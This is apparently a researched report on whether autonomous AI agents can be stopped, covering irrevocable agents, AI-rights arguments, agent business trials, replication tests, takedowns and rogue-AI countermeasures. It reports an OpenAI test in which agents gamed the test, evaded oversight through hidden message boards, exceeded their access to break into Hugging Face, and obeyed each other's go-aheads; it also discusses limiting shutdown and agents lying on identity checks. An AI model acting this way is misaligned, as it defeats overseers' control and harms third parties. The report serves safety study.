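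A promise can also be irrevocable when the agent isn't. If the creators of a coin want to guarantee that they won't sell before 2030, a smart contract can lock up their coins until then, with no AI involved. An agent helps only when keeping the promise takes judgment. But one speaker in the study said that ordinary code is strict, while language models hallucinate and make surprising decisions. An irrevocable agent is therefore most useful for promises that take judgment, which is also where its mistakes are hardest to foresee.

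Shared control might preserve most of the promise. One participant suggested that a group of key-holders could jointly freeze an agent. Suppose any five of nine trustees can stop it, and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. A single owner with the same chance of being corrupt could break the promise 10% of the time, but the chance that five or more trustees are corrupt is less than 0.1%. If each trustee has an 80% chance of being available and willing to act in an emergency, there is a 98% chance that at least five will be. The trustees would have to be actually independent, unlike nine investors in the same coin.

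### Carrying out a dead person's wishes

In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) imagine a commitment that even the person who made it could no longer change. The person works out instructions in long interviews with an AI system and can watch a simulated agent follow them. After the person dies, anyone can report the death by putting down a deposit. Records and witnesses support the claim, others have time to challenge it, and any authenticated sign of life overrides it. Once the process confirms the death, the instructions become permanent and an agent takes over the money set aside for it. People can shut down the agent only through a procedure that the person approved in advance.

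The agent would cover its costs from the return on its money. At $225 a month, the average cost of one of the web-design firm's agents, it would need $67,500 invested at 4% a year. So far the project only simulates wills. One participant asked for an agent that would retouch their social media photos forever, and another wondered whether an agent could keep atoning for things they regretted.

A human executor can refuse an instruction, which is sometimes a good thing. As Hu and Long note, Kafka trusted his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and we have *The Trial* because Brod didn't. An agent that nobody could override might have burned them. The author can specify in advance when the agent should stop, but only for situations the author foresaw.

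### Legal rights as a way to avoid conflict

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also propose limiting people's power to shut AI systems down, but to keep humans safe. They consider a capable AI system whose goals differ from its owner's. The owner has reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the system has reason to prevent this. They model the situation as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. In each cell below, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

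| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which an ordinary shutdown counts as a human attack. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other doesn't. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though peace would have given them 3,000 each.

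Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down, the obvious remedy, would be unreliable on its own. Owners could still make the AI work for them all the time. In one version, the right improves the AI's position just enough that it obeys, for a payoff of 1,500, and humans get 3,500. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, this no longer works, because humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile and would keep less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Humans also lose something for as long as they honor the right, so an AI would expect them to withdraw it eventually.

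Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. A single trade might be worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can keep trading indefinitely unless one attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than an attack could bring.

These rights limit arbitrary shutdown because contracts are worth little without them. An AI gains nothing from a trade if its owner can take the proceeds, and an offer from someone who may freely destroy it is more like a threat. The web-design firm's sponsor can currently close the business for any reason. If the agents owned their savings and had their own contract with the host, a sponsor who closed it without good cause might have to pay damages. A court could still punish the agents for fraud. Salib and Goldstein argue that punishment would deter the agents only once they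 had such rights, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has nothing to lose.

Their model depends heavily on how long trade lasts. They leave out discounting (the lower value people put on later gains) and say including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade has a probability *d* of being the last, the expected total is 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, each side would need to believe that the chance of a breakdown within a year was under about 20%. An owner who can shut the AI down at will makes a breakdown more likely, which supports the case for restricting that power. For the same reason, weakly enforced rights might change nothing. Even with secure rights, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking first.

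Salib and Goldstein's evidence that trade reduces violence is about humans, such as the finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. AI systems might respond differently, and trade with them would last only as long as humans had something to sell that they wanted. The argument also doesn't cover AI that people can reliably control, so it gives the web-design firm's sponsor no reason to give up a switch that works.

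### Who pays when something goes wrong

An ordinary agent usually has an owner who can be held responsible for the harm it does. Hu and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an irrevocable agent falls on the developer who gave up control, the people whose computers run it, the holders of its tokens, or nobody. One developer told them that his team remained legally responsible for whatever their agent did because they kept it running. If courts agree, developers would have a bad incentive, because they could reduce their liability by giving up the power to stop their agents.

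Errors are also harder to correct once an agent is sealed. In the Spore.fun experiment, attackers flooded an agent's social media feed with posts about a token until the agent treated the token as its own. An operator can normally clear a false memory or switch the agent off, but sealing the agent may prevent both. Agents on another participant's app had already published material that broke community rules and that nobody could delete. Defenders can cite one participant's statement that most of these agents still stop working when somebody cuts off their data or model access. This dependence makes today's agents less dangerous, but also makes their promises less reliable.

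Legal personhood could make it even harder to hold people responsible. Suppose the law treated the web-design firm's agents as a person, and their developer took out the $3,000 surplus every month, much as in the profit-sharing arrangement in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. After ten years, the developer would have $360,000 and the agents would have $9,000 for the next month's bills. If the agents then caused $200,000 in damage, their victims could recover at most $9,000 from them. Courts sometimes hold a company's owners liable for emptying it like this, and they would need a similar rule for agents.

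### Personhood with assets a court can seize

One compromise would be limited legal personhood, which would let an agent own money, make contracts and be sued, but only if it kept enough assets within a court's reach. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* proposes something close to this. It argues against banning all self-sovereign agents because those shut out of lawful work would turn to crime. Instead, each agent would have a permanent identifier. Agents that broke the law would have their assets frozen and lose access to the lawful economy, while the rest could trade. Agents without a responsible human might not be allowed to buy houses or operate bulldozers. The essay acknowledges that nobody is close to building the identity system this would need.

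Seizing assets compensates victims, but whether it deters agents is disputed. A participant in Hu and colleagues' study argued that agents cannot be punished because they have no body to feel pain. Salib and Goldstein would answer that an agent doesn't have to feel pain to be deterred, because if it needs money for its goals, it has reason to avoid losing it. Their answer is plausible for an agent that plans ahead, but not for one that attackers have tricked into misreading its own accounts.

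The required assets would also be large. To cover $200,000 in damage, the web-design firm would have to save its whole surplus for more than five years. Most such firms would therefore need insurance, and an insurer could require a working off-switch. An agent that expected to lose in court might move its savings into a cryptocurrency that no issuer can freeze, so the authorities would need to hold a deposit before the agent began trading.

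## Whether an agent-run organization can survive losing its hosts, money and accounts

If people cut off the web-design firm's host, bank and accounts, its agents would need income, a copy running somewhere else, a model for that copy to use, and new suppliers willing to take the firm's money. Researchers have tested some of these abilities separately. The business experiments of 2025 and 2026 measured earning, but none took away all of an agent's support to see how long it would last.

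### Whether agents can earn enough

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while Andon Labs employees stocked it and acted as the wholesaler. The shop lost money. Anthropic reported that Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist.

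Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models, better tools and two more agents, one of them acting as chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic largely credits fixed procedures, such as making Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The chief executive was less useful. It ran on the same model as Claudius and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

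People still delivered the goods, checked every purchase and rescued the agents from customers' tricks. An employee warned the agents when they were about to agree to a contract for onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded another of these machines to give away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

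Agents do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine with no human help. It must find suppliers, haggle by email, restock the machine and pay a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it and others go out of business. On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra came first with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, and the best score had been rising by about $822 a month.

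That balance excludes the cost of running the model. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for. At an assumed $25 per million, those tokens cost $1,500 to $2,500, and the text the model reads would add to that. GPT-6 Astra would probably still make a profit, but a weaker model that ended the year with $2,000 would not.

Agent-run shops that pay real rent and wages have done badly so far. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave a Gemini-based agent called Mona $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. Mona arranged electricity and internet service, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000.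 Some of that went to setup, but the café had not recovered by November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the model alone cost at least as much as the café took in.

Andon Labs' store in San Francisco started with more money. Its agent, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The store was still losing money in September. People also had the final say over staff. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that when Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, humans reviewed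 the decision and carried it out.

An online business doesn't have to pay for rent or baristas, so it is a fairer comparison for the web-design firm. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent with $350 and its own computer took over a working iPhone app with 61 users and was told to grow the business. After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the experiment had lost $447. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300 and a computer for 72 hours. They earned nothing. The experiment cost about $360 in purchases and $2,800 to run the models, although most of them chose to sit idle most of the time.

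One of the seven, Qwen 3.8, did lose a service when it sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then switched to invoicing strangers through the payment company Stripe for more than $12,000 of work it had never done. So an agent can get around the loss of one channel without anyone telling it how. But Qwen already had access to Stripe, and the invoices brought in no money.

The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, let three leading models start five businesses each. Every business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting and the ability to create more agents. The businesses opened on November 30, 2026, and ran for 77 hours. All fifteen lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the totals for each model.

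| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. Claude Fable 5.2 found real customers, mainly for funeral programs and energy-code reports for builders, but spent more on advertising than it earned. The average business lost $183 in three days, and at that rate its $1,000 would have lasted about 17 days. These figures leave out the cost of the models. Three days is a very short trial, however. Most new businesses lose money in their first week, and a business that stopped advertising would have spent its money more slowly.

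Agents also do poorly on tests of paid work. *Self-Sovereign Agent* reports that the best agent in 2025 succeeded 2.5% of the time on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of entire freelance projects. The models tested then are now several generations old, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six current models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

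An agent with very low costs might not need to work at that standard. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. A dollar an hour is $168 a week, so an agent that matched both figures would have about $32 a week left for servers and other expenses. It might survive on that, though a change in the blogging platform's rules could end its income.

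The evidence therefore doesn't support assuming that today's agents, working without people, could earn the web-design firm's surplus of $3,000 a month. That could change soon, given how quickly the simulated scores are rising. An organization with savings in a cryptocurrency wallet could also keep running for a while after its income stops, if suppliers accept the money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* lists services that already sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, so a frozen bank account wouldn't necessarily cut the agents off from a model.

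### Whether agents can set up copies elsewhere

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divided self-copying into four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there. It had 86 tasks in 20 families. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine when tested on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to build a setup that would keep running for long.

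If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Counting any success in ten attempts as a pass is fair for a task the agent can repeat without penalty, such as fixing an installation that keeps crashing. It overstates the agent's chances of passing identity checks, because a service may close the account after the first failure and warn others about the applicant.

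In December 2025 the institute reported that models' success rates on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests used simplified environments, and passing separate tasks doesn't show that a model can produce a working copy of itself. If copying required four stages and an agent had a 60% chance of passing each one, it would succeed about 13% of the time. At 90% per stage, it would succeed about two times in three. Modest improvements in reliability at each stage can therefore make successful copying much more common.

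Identity checks still cause trouble for agents, but no longer only because the agents lack skill. Faisal recounts that during Andon Labs' November test, GPT-6.2 Astra would not agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses and asked for a person's help 21 times. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false date of birth, while Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up and carried on. An agent's success in opening new accounts therefore depends partly on how its developer trained it to treat false statements, and someone who wanted an agent to survive a shutdown could choose a model that lies. Andon Labs had also supplied the bank accounts and hosting, which are harder to get than a login for an ordinary website.

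An agent-run organization can copy itself much more easily before a shutdown than after one. Storing a copy of the web-design firm's programs and records would cost a few dollars a month, but something would have to start the programs. A second set of servers running all the time would cost about $1,200 a month, as much as the first set, and the firm could afford that out of its surplus. So whether an organization survives losing a host depends heavily on whether its agents had permission to prepare for it.

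### Losing the model

A copy of the programs can't do anything without a model. The developers of closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, keep the weights on servers they or their partners control and sell access to the models. An agent that uses a closed model stops working if the provider cuts off its access, however many hosts it has. The agent may open a new account under another name, but the provider can look for the same pattern of use and close that account too.

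Nobody can cut off access to an open-weight model, because people who already have the file can keep running it. A government could forbid hosting companies to offer the model, but that would only leave fewer hosts to choose from.

In September, Chinese models were about 111 days behind Western ones on Andon Labs' simulated vending business. This is a rough guide to the gap between open and closed models, because the best open-weight models are Chinese, though the two groups aren't the same. The leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, finished its simulated year with $8,314, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 and a little over half of GPT-6 Astra's balance. An agent that lost the best closed model and switched to GLM-5.2 might keep about half its profit in this kind of business. The lag also limits how long a provider has power over an agent, because open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw,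 may match the skill of today's closed models in about four months.

However, running such a model privately is expensive. If it has 700 billion parameters stored at one byte each, the weights alone fill 700 gigabytes and require a server with about eight large data-center chips. At $3 an hour per chip, that server costs about $17,500 a month, well above the web-design firm's revenue of $12,000. A model small enough for one chip would cost about $2,200 a month but would do worse work.

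Most agents would instead buy access to an open-weight model from a company that runs it for many customers. This is cheap, but the company can close the agent's account, just as the developer of a closed model can. But dozens of companies may sell access to the same open-weight model, and to stop the agent, people would have to persuade all of them to cut it off.

### What happened when people tried to stop distributed systems

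People have tried to stop systems that nobody could switch off in one place, but nobody has yet had to find and shut down an agent-run business across many hosts.

Emotet was a botnet, a large group of computers that criminals had infected and controlled remotely. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected machines between April 2020 and January 2021. That January, police from eight countries took over its several hundred control servers around the world. The infected computers then connected to police servers, and police used the botnet's own update system to send them a file that removed the malware in April. By November 2021, Emotet was back. Police had shut down the network within days, but some of Emotet's operators were still free and still had their software.

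The police could stop Emotet without visiting 1.6 million homes because all the infected machines took orders from the same servers. Agents that share a wallet or model provider have a similar weak point, but agents that each hold their own money and plan for themselves might not. They could also change their methods during the operation, which Emotet's programs could do only when a person updated them. However, Emotet ran on computers that other people had paid for, while an agent running a business has to pay for its machines and so leaves a trail of bills. It also needs far more computing power than malware hidden on a home computer.

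The theft from The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, tested whether people could reverse transactions on a ledger that was supposed to be irreversible. On June 17, 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in the fund's code and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million. The code prevented the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. In that time, Ethereum's developers wrote software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw it, and most of the network adopted the change on July 20. A minority refused and continued the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

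A community with no central authority can act together if it has time, and here the code happened to allow a month. An agent would seldom leave that much time, because it continually spends its income on servers and model access. By the time anyone had agreed on new software, the money would belong to suppliers who had done nothing wrong. Rewriting the ledger also does not affect the machines the agent runs on.

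Tornado Cash is a closer match for an agent with no owner. It is a set of smart contracts that mix many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't tell who paid whom, and its developers had given up the power to change the main contracts. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, saying that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Circle immediately froze dollar tokens at the sanctioned addresses, and the software site GitHub removed the project's code. The contracts kept working for anyone willing to use them.

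In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by imposing the sanctions, because the sanctions law covers property, and a contract that no one can own, change or withdraw from use is not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Prosecutors had more success against the developers. A Dutch court sentenced one to more than five years in prison, and a New York jury convicted another of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

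An agent that kept its rules in a smart contract could rely on the same ruling to protect the contract, but probably little else. Its server belongs to a hosting company and its stablecoins have an issuer, so the law can reach both. Tornado Cash could also outlast the sanctions because it had no running costs. Its users pay the network's fee for each transaction, so the contracts can stay available for years without a customer. The web-design firm's agents would spend $9,000 a month even without customers.

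In all three cases, people succeeded quickly where the system had a shared dependency that a few organizations controlled. Only things that cost nothing to keep survived: the criminals' saved code, the old ledger and the contracts. An agent-run business can also leave behind a file that costs almost nothing to keep, but it can't trade without suppliers, which are much more expensive and visible.

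### Last resorts

If agents spread across the world's computers and threatened to kill on a large scale, governments might consider measures too extreme to use against a fraudulent web-design firm. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assesses three that the United States could conceivably attempt alone and at short notice: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the internet, and specialized AI that attacks the rogue AI.

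**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon exploding high above the ground produces a pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter, the pulse would put 500 volts across a one-centimeter antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to about a tenth, and a data center may offer better protection than a house. Each explosion would create a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

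The damage to power grids could hurt people more than it hurt the AI, especially if the AI had backups or shielded robots. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer points out that if the authorities knew which data centers to hit, they could cut the power to those instead.

Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet. In the first, the largest network operators would stop announcing the routes by which data reaches them. If they all did so at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and nobody publishes a full list of them.

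The second option is to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. This looks more feasible. Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Because other servers store copies of the information, most lookups would keep working for about a day before failing. An AI could avoid the problem completely by using numerical addresses, which are hard for people to remember but easy for software to store.

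The third option is to disconnect the internet's physical equipment. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 undersea cables, either working or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still carry some. Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to help. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without an internet to coordinate the search.

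**Specialized AI.** One kind of specialized AI, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up their computing power. Another would hunt for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Vermeer considers this approach more promising than the other two, but highly speculative. The hunter's makers could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could steal. But a hunter with tight limits might lose to a rogue AI that has none, and removing those limits might turn the hunter into a second rogue AI. The rogue AI might also find and use a kill switch built into the vermin.

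Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, so governments should plan together in advance and concentrate on prevention. He deliberately leaves out smaller measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting a data center's power, which are the ones that matter for any agent-run organization that exists today. Vermeer told Hall that local action could be enough for the incidents seen so far, even though stopping an AI everywhere would be almost impossible. Local action requires defenders to know where the system is running.

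RAND also tested the decision with people. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior US officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack. At first the players did not know who was responsible. After a week of game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure for unknown reasons.

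The players preferred different responses depending on whom they blamed, and a response suited to an attack by China was incompatible with one suited to a rogue AI. Many thought that by the time the agents had spread so far, an effective response might be nearly impossible. They asked for faster analysis, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis. The exercise suggests that officials could lose a week, or choose the wrong measure, while identifying the attacker, though it can't show whether a real shutdown would work. By the birth-death arithmetic, if each copy made another about once a week and nobody removed any, 40 copies would grow to more than 100 during a lost week.

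### Preparing the physical world

According to Gruetzemacher (2026) in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, an AI would need data centers, networks, electricity, factories and robots to operate worldwide without people, though some of these might be enough to keep it going in one region. To stop it, people would have to cut off these resources and then remove the AI before anyone restores them. If the power comes back first, dormant copies can start again, much as the Emotet malware returned after its servers went down.

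The right preparation depends on whether the system is working against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, such as trading agents that drive one another into a spiral, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt a falling stock market. These can be quick and fairly cheap because cutting the connection ends the trouble. An AI that is resisting may adapt to the first measure, so the people trying to stop it need a planned series of increasingly strong measures, each with someone authorized to order it.

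Some of Gruetzemacher's proposals would make an AI easier to cut off, such as giving people a physical way to shut down energy supplies quickly that no software could override. Others, such as food reserves, dependable supplies of medicine and spare power systems, would make the cutoff easier to live through. Officials who know that hospitals can manage for a week without a regional data center are more likely to order it closed. Gruetzemacher adds that such preparations might deter an AI from trying to take control, since it could be less sure of winning. That is plausible for a system that plans far ahead, but there is no evidence for it yet.

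Gruetzemacher considers these measures politically easier than slowing AI development. They would also help in a flood or a war, which should win them some support. But spare transformers and stocks of medicine cost money every year, and a government looking for savings may cut them before anyone needs to shut down a data center.

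## Whether misconduct is noticed and stopped in time

Revoking a key or closing a data center helps only if somebody notices the misconduct while there is still harm to prevent. The fullest test of this so far came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI owned the computers, could read the agents' reasoning and could end any run, but it began stopping the agents only on July 19, nearly ten weeks after they started leaving each other messages.

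The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. To measure everything the models could do, it had turned off some of the safeguards in the versions its customers use. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

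### Warnings from May to July

On May 12, during an earlier training run, an agent left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking other agents for a file it could not find. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the store became a message board. By May 26 agents had also reached the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and some of the internet access. But the leaders who handled the security incident in July did not know about the board or understand its significance.

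On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the package store. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and the people who investigated traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' traffic crashed the store late on July 4. On July 5 OpenAI's responders found an administrator account that no human had authorized, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the store, which also erased the message board, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8 and had a new message board that afternoon.

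The revocation disabled the old credentials as intended, but the new agents found other ways to communicate and get online. Some of them were versions of the research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was running. They may have learned in that training to look for such a channel, and deleting the board could not remove that habit from the model's weights.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

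The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the new board between July 8 and July 13 and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

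Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they expected a second check on how they had obtained it. Most of those that joined the attack hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the scoring worked. OpenAI did not check how the agents got the codes, so they could have passed without the attack by submitting the codes they already had.

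On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. The agents got their first secrets from Hugging Face's own servers early on July 11. Over the next two days they ran commands on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's computing system and downloaded four private code repositories.

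The disclosed damage was limited. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, gives Hugging Face's count of the agents' actions as roughly 17,600 over four and a half days, or fewer than three a minute. The web-design firm's agents take 400 actions a minute, so a business could do this much damage without working unusually fast.

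### What stopped the agents

Several different events interrupted the activity, and something continued after almost all of them.

| Date | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| July 5 | OpenAI took the package store offline and revoked credentials | New test runs started on July 7, and agents were online again by July 8 |
| July 12, about 01:30 UTC | Most agents on the board stopped at once, for unknown reasons | Other agents kept attacking Hugging Face |
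| July 13 | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents | Agents kept working inside OpenAI's network |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones | Other work using related models |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives | No further activity that OpenAI has reported |

All eleven agents that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face had stopped by early morning on July 12. This did more than anything else to end the attack, but nobody has explained why it happened. Wijk and colleagues doubt that the agents had used up their computing budgets, because two batches with different starting times ended together and the agents had not been discussing a common deadline. They think an external process probably killed the agents, but they did not examine the ends of the runs to confirm it. OpenAI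 lists no intervention at that time, and it did not connect its agents to the attack until eight days later. There is therefore no good basis for crediting a safeguard or a person with stopping the agents.

Hugging Face deliberately locked the agents out on July 13. The company did not know whose agents they were, but it could still cancel their credentials. It also asked Modal, a cloud company, to remove them from a customer's machine that they had used as a base. Some agents noticed that their keys had stopped working. One reported this on the board, and another decided to wait for the service to recover. Activity had already fallen sharply by then, so the lockout doesn't show how well Hugging Face would have coped with all 700 agents at once.

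It also had no effect on what the agents did at OpenAI. On July 19, agents running on a different model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. This did not require any agent to keep running from one week to the next. If the web-design firm's sponsor stopped all 40 agents but left their shared files in place, new agents might similarly continue the old ones' work.

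OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day, and its responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself, and gained control of a computing cluster. Early on July 20, the responders disabled 311 parts of the package store the agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. Later that day they found the link to Hugging Face, and OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21.

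OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work on the research model's family by July 23. It then found one more version, which had little traffic, and shut that down on July 29. Even with complete control over its own computers, OpenAI needed ten days after the alert to find everything it wanted to stop.

### Why the early warnings did not lead to a stop

OpenAI had the technical means to end the runs, and no bank, court or hosting company prevented it from doing so. In May, the people who saw the message board did not get the news to those who could have acted on it. In June, the investigators knew about the board and decided to let the run continue. In July, OpenAI stopped the tests for about two days, then restarted them without understanding what the agents had been doing.

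The June decision is easier to understand given that ExploitGym asks agents to hack. An alert that one of them is scanning a network looks much like the test working as intended. A sponsor could make the same mistake with an agent that sends marketing emails, because a burst of fraudulent emails might look like successful marketing. But the June responders had also found that agents that were supposed to be separate were communicating, though nothing in the test required it.

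OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company should have responded sooner to some of these early signals, and blames weaknesses in how it passed on warnings. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September and called it "reckless" to continue testing in an environment OpenAI knew the agents had compromised.

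Weekends may also have slowed the response. The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on a Saturday or Sunday, and the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers on a Saturday. Three alerts are too few to show that the timing caused any delay. Still, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. An agent-run business would need the same, since its agents also run on weekends.

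Some of the agents' activity took much longer to come to light. 80,000 Hours recounts that on September 4 independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, using it as another message board. A week later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also attacked the software service RubyGems two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, though it described their actions as "benign tasks". So even a company searching its own records for misconduct can take months to give a full account of it.

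### Agents that gave each other orders

The agents on the board organized themselves in ways that would make stopping only some of them unreliable. One agent became a major coordinator, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The agent that founded the board had given this coordinator a file of notes because the coordinator had more computing budget left. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from this coordinator, sometimes through other agents.

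Losing a member did not necessarily stop a project. In one case, when an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over. In the July 12 stop, activity fell sharply when all the main coordinators disappeared, but hundreds of ordinary agents disappeared with them, so it is unclear whether removing only the coordinators would have been enough.

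The agents also had their own stop commands, which let them ask others to hold off, veto a plan or claim ownership of a task. Sometimes these worked, and a group waited for permission before continuing. In another case, an agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began publishing cryptographic keys so that others could check who had sent a command.

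OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it judged that attacking Hugging Face was outside its instructions. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. Neither the stop nor the go-ahead put a human in charge. A firm whose agents approve each other's actions runs the same risk.

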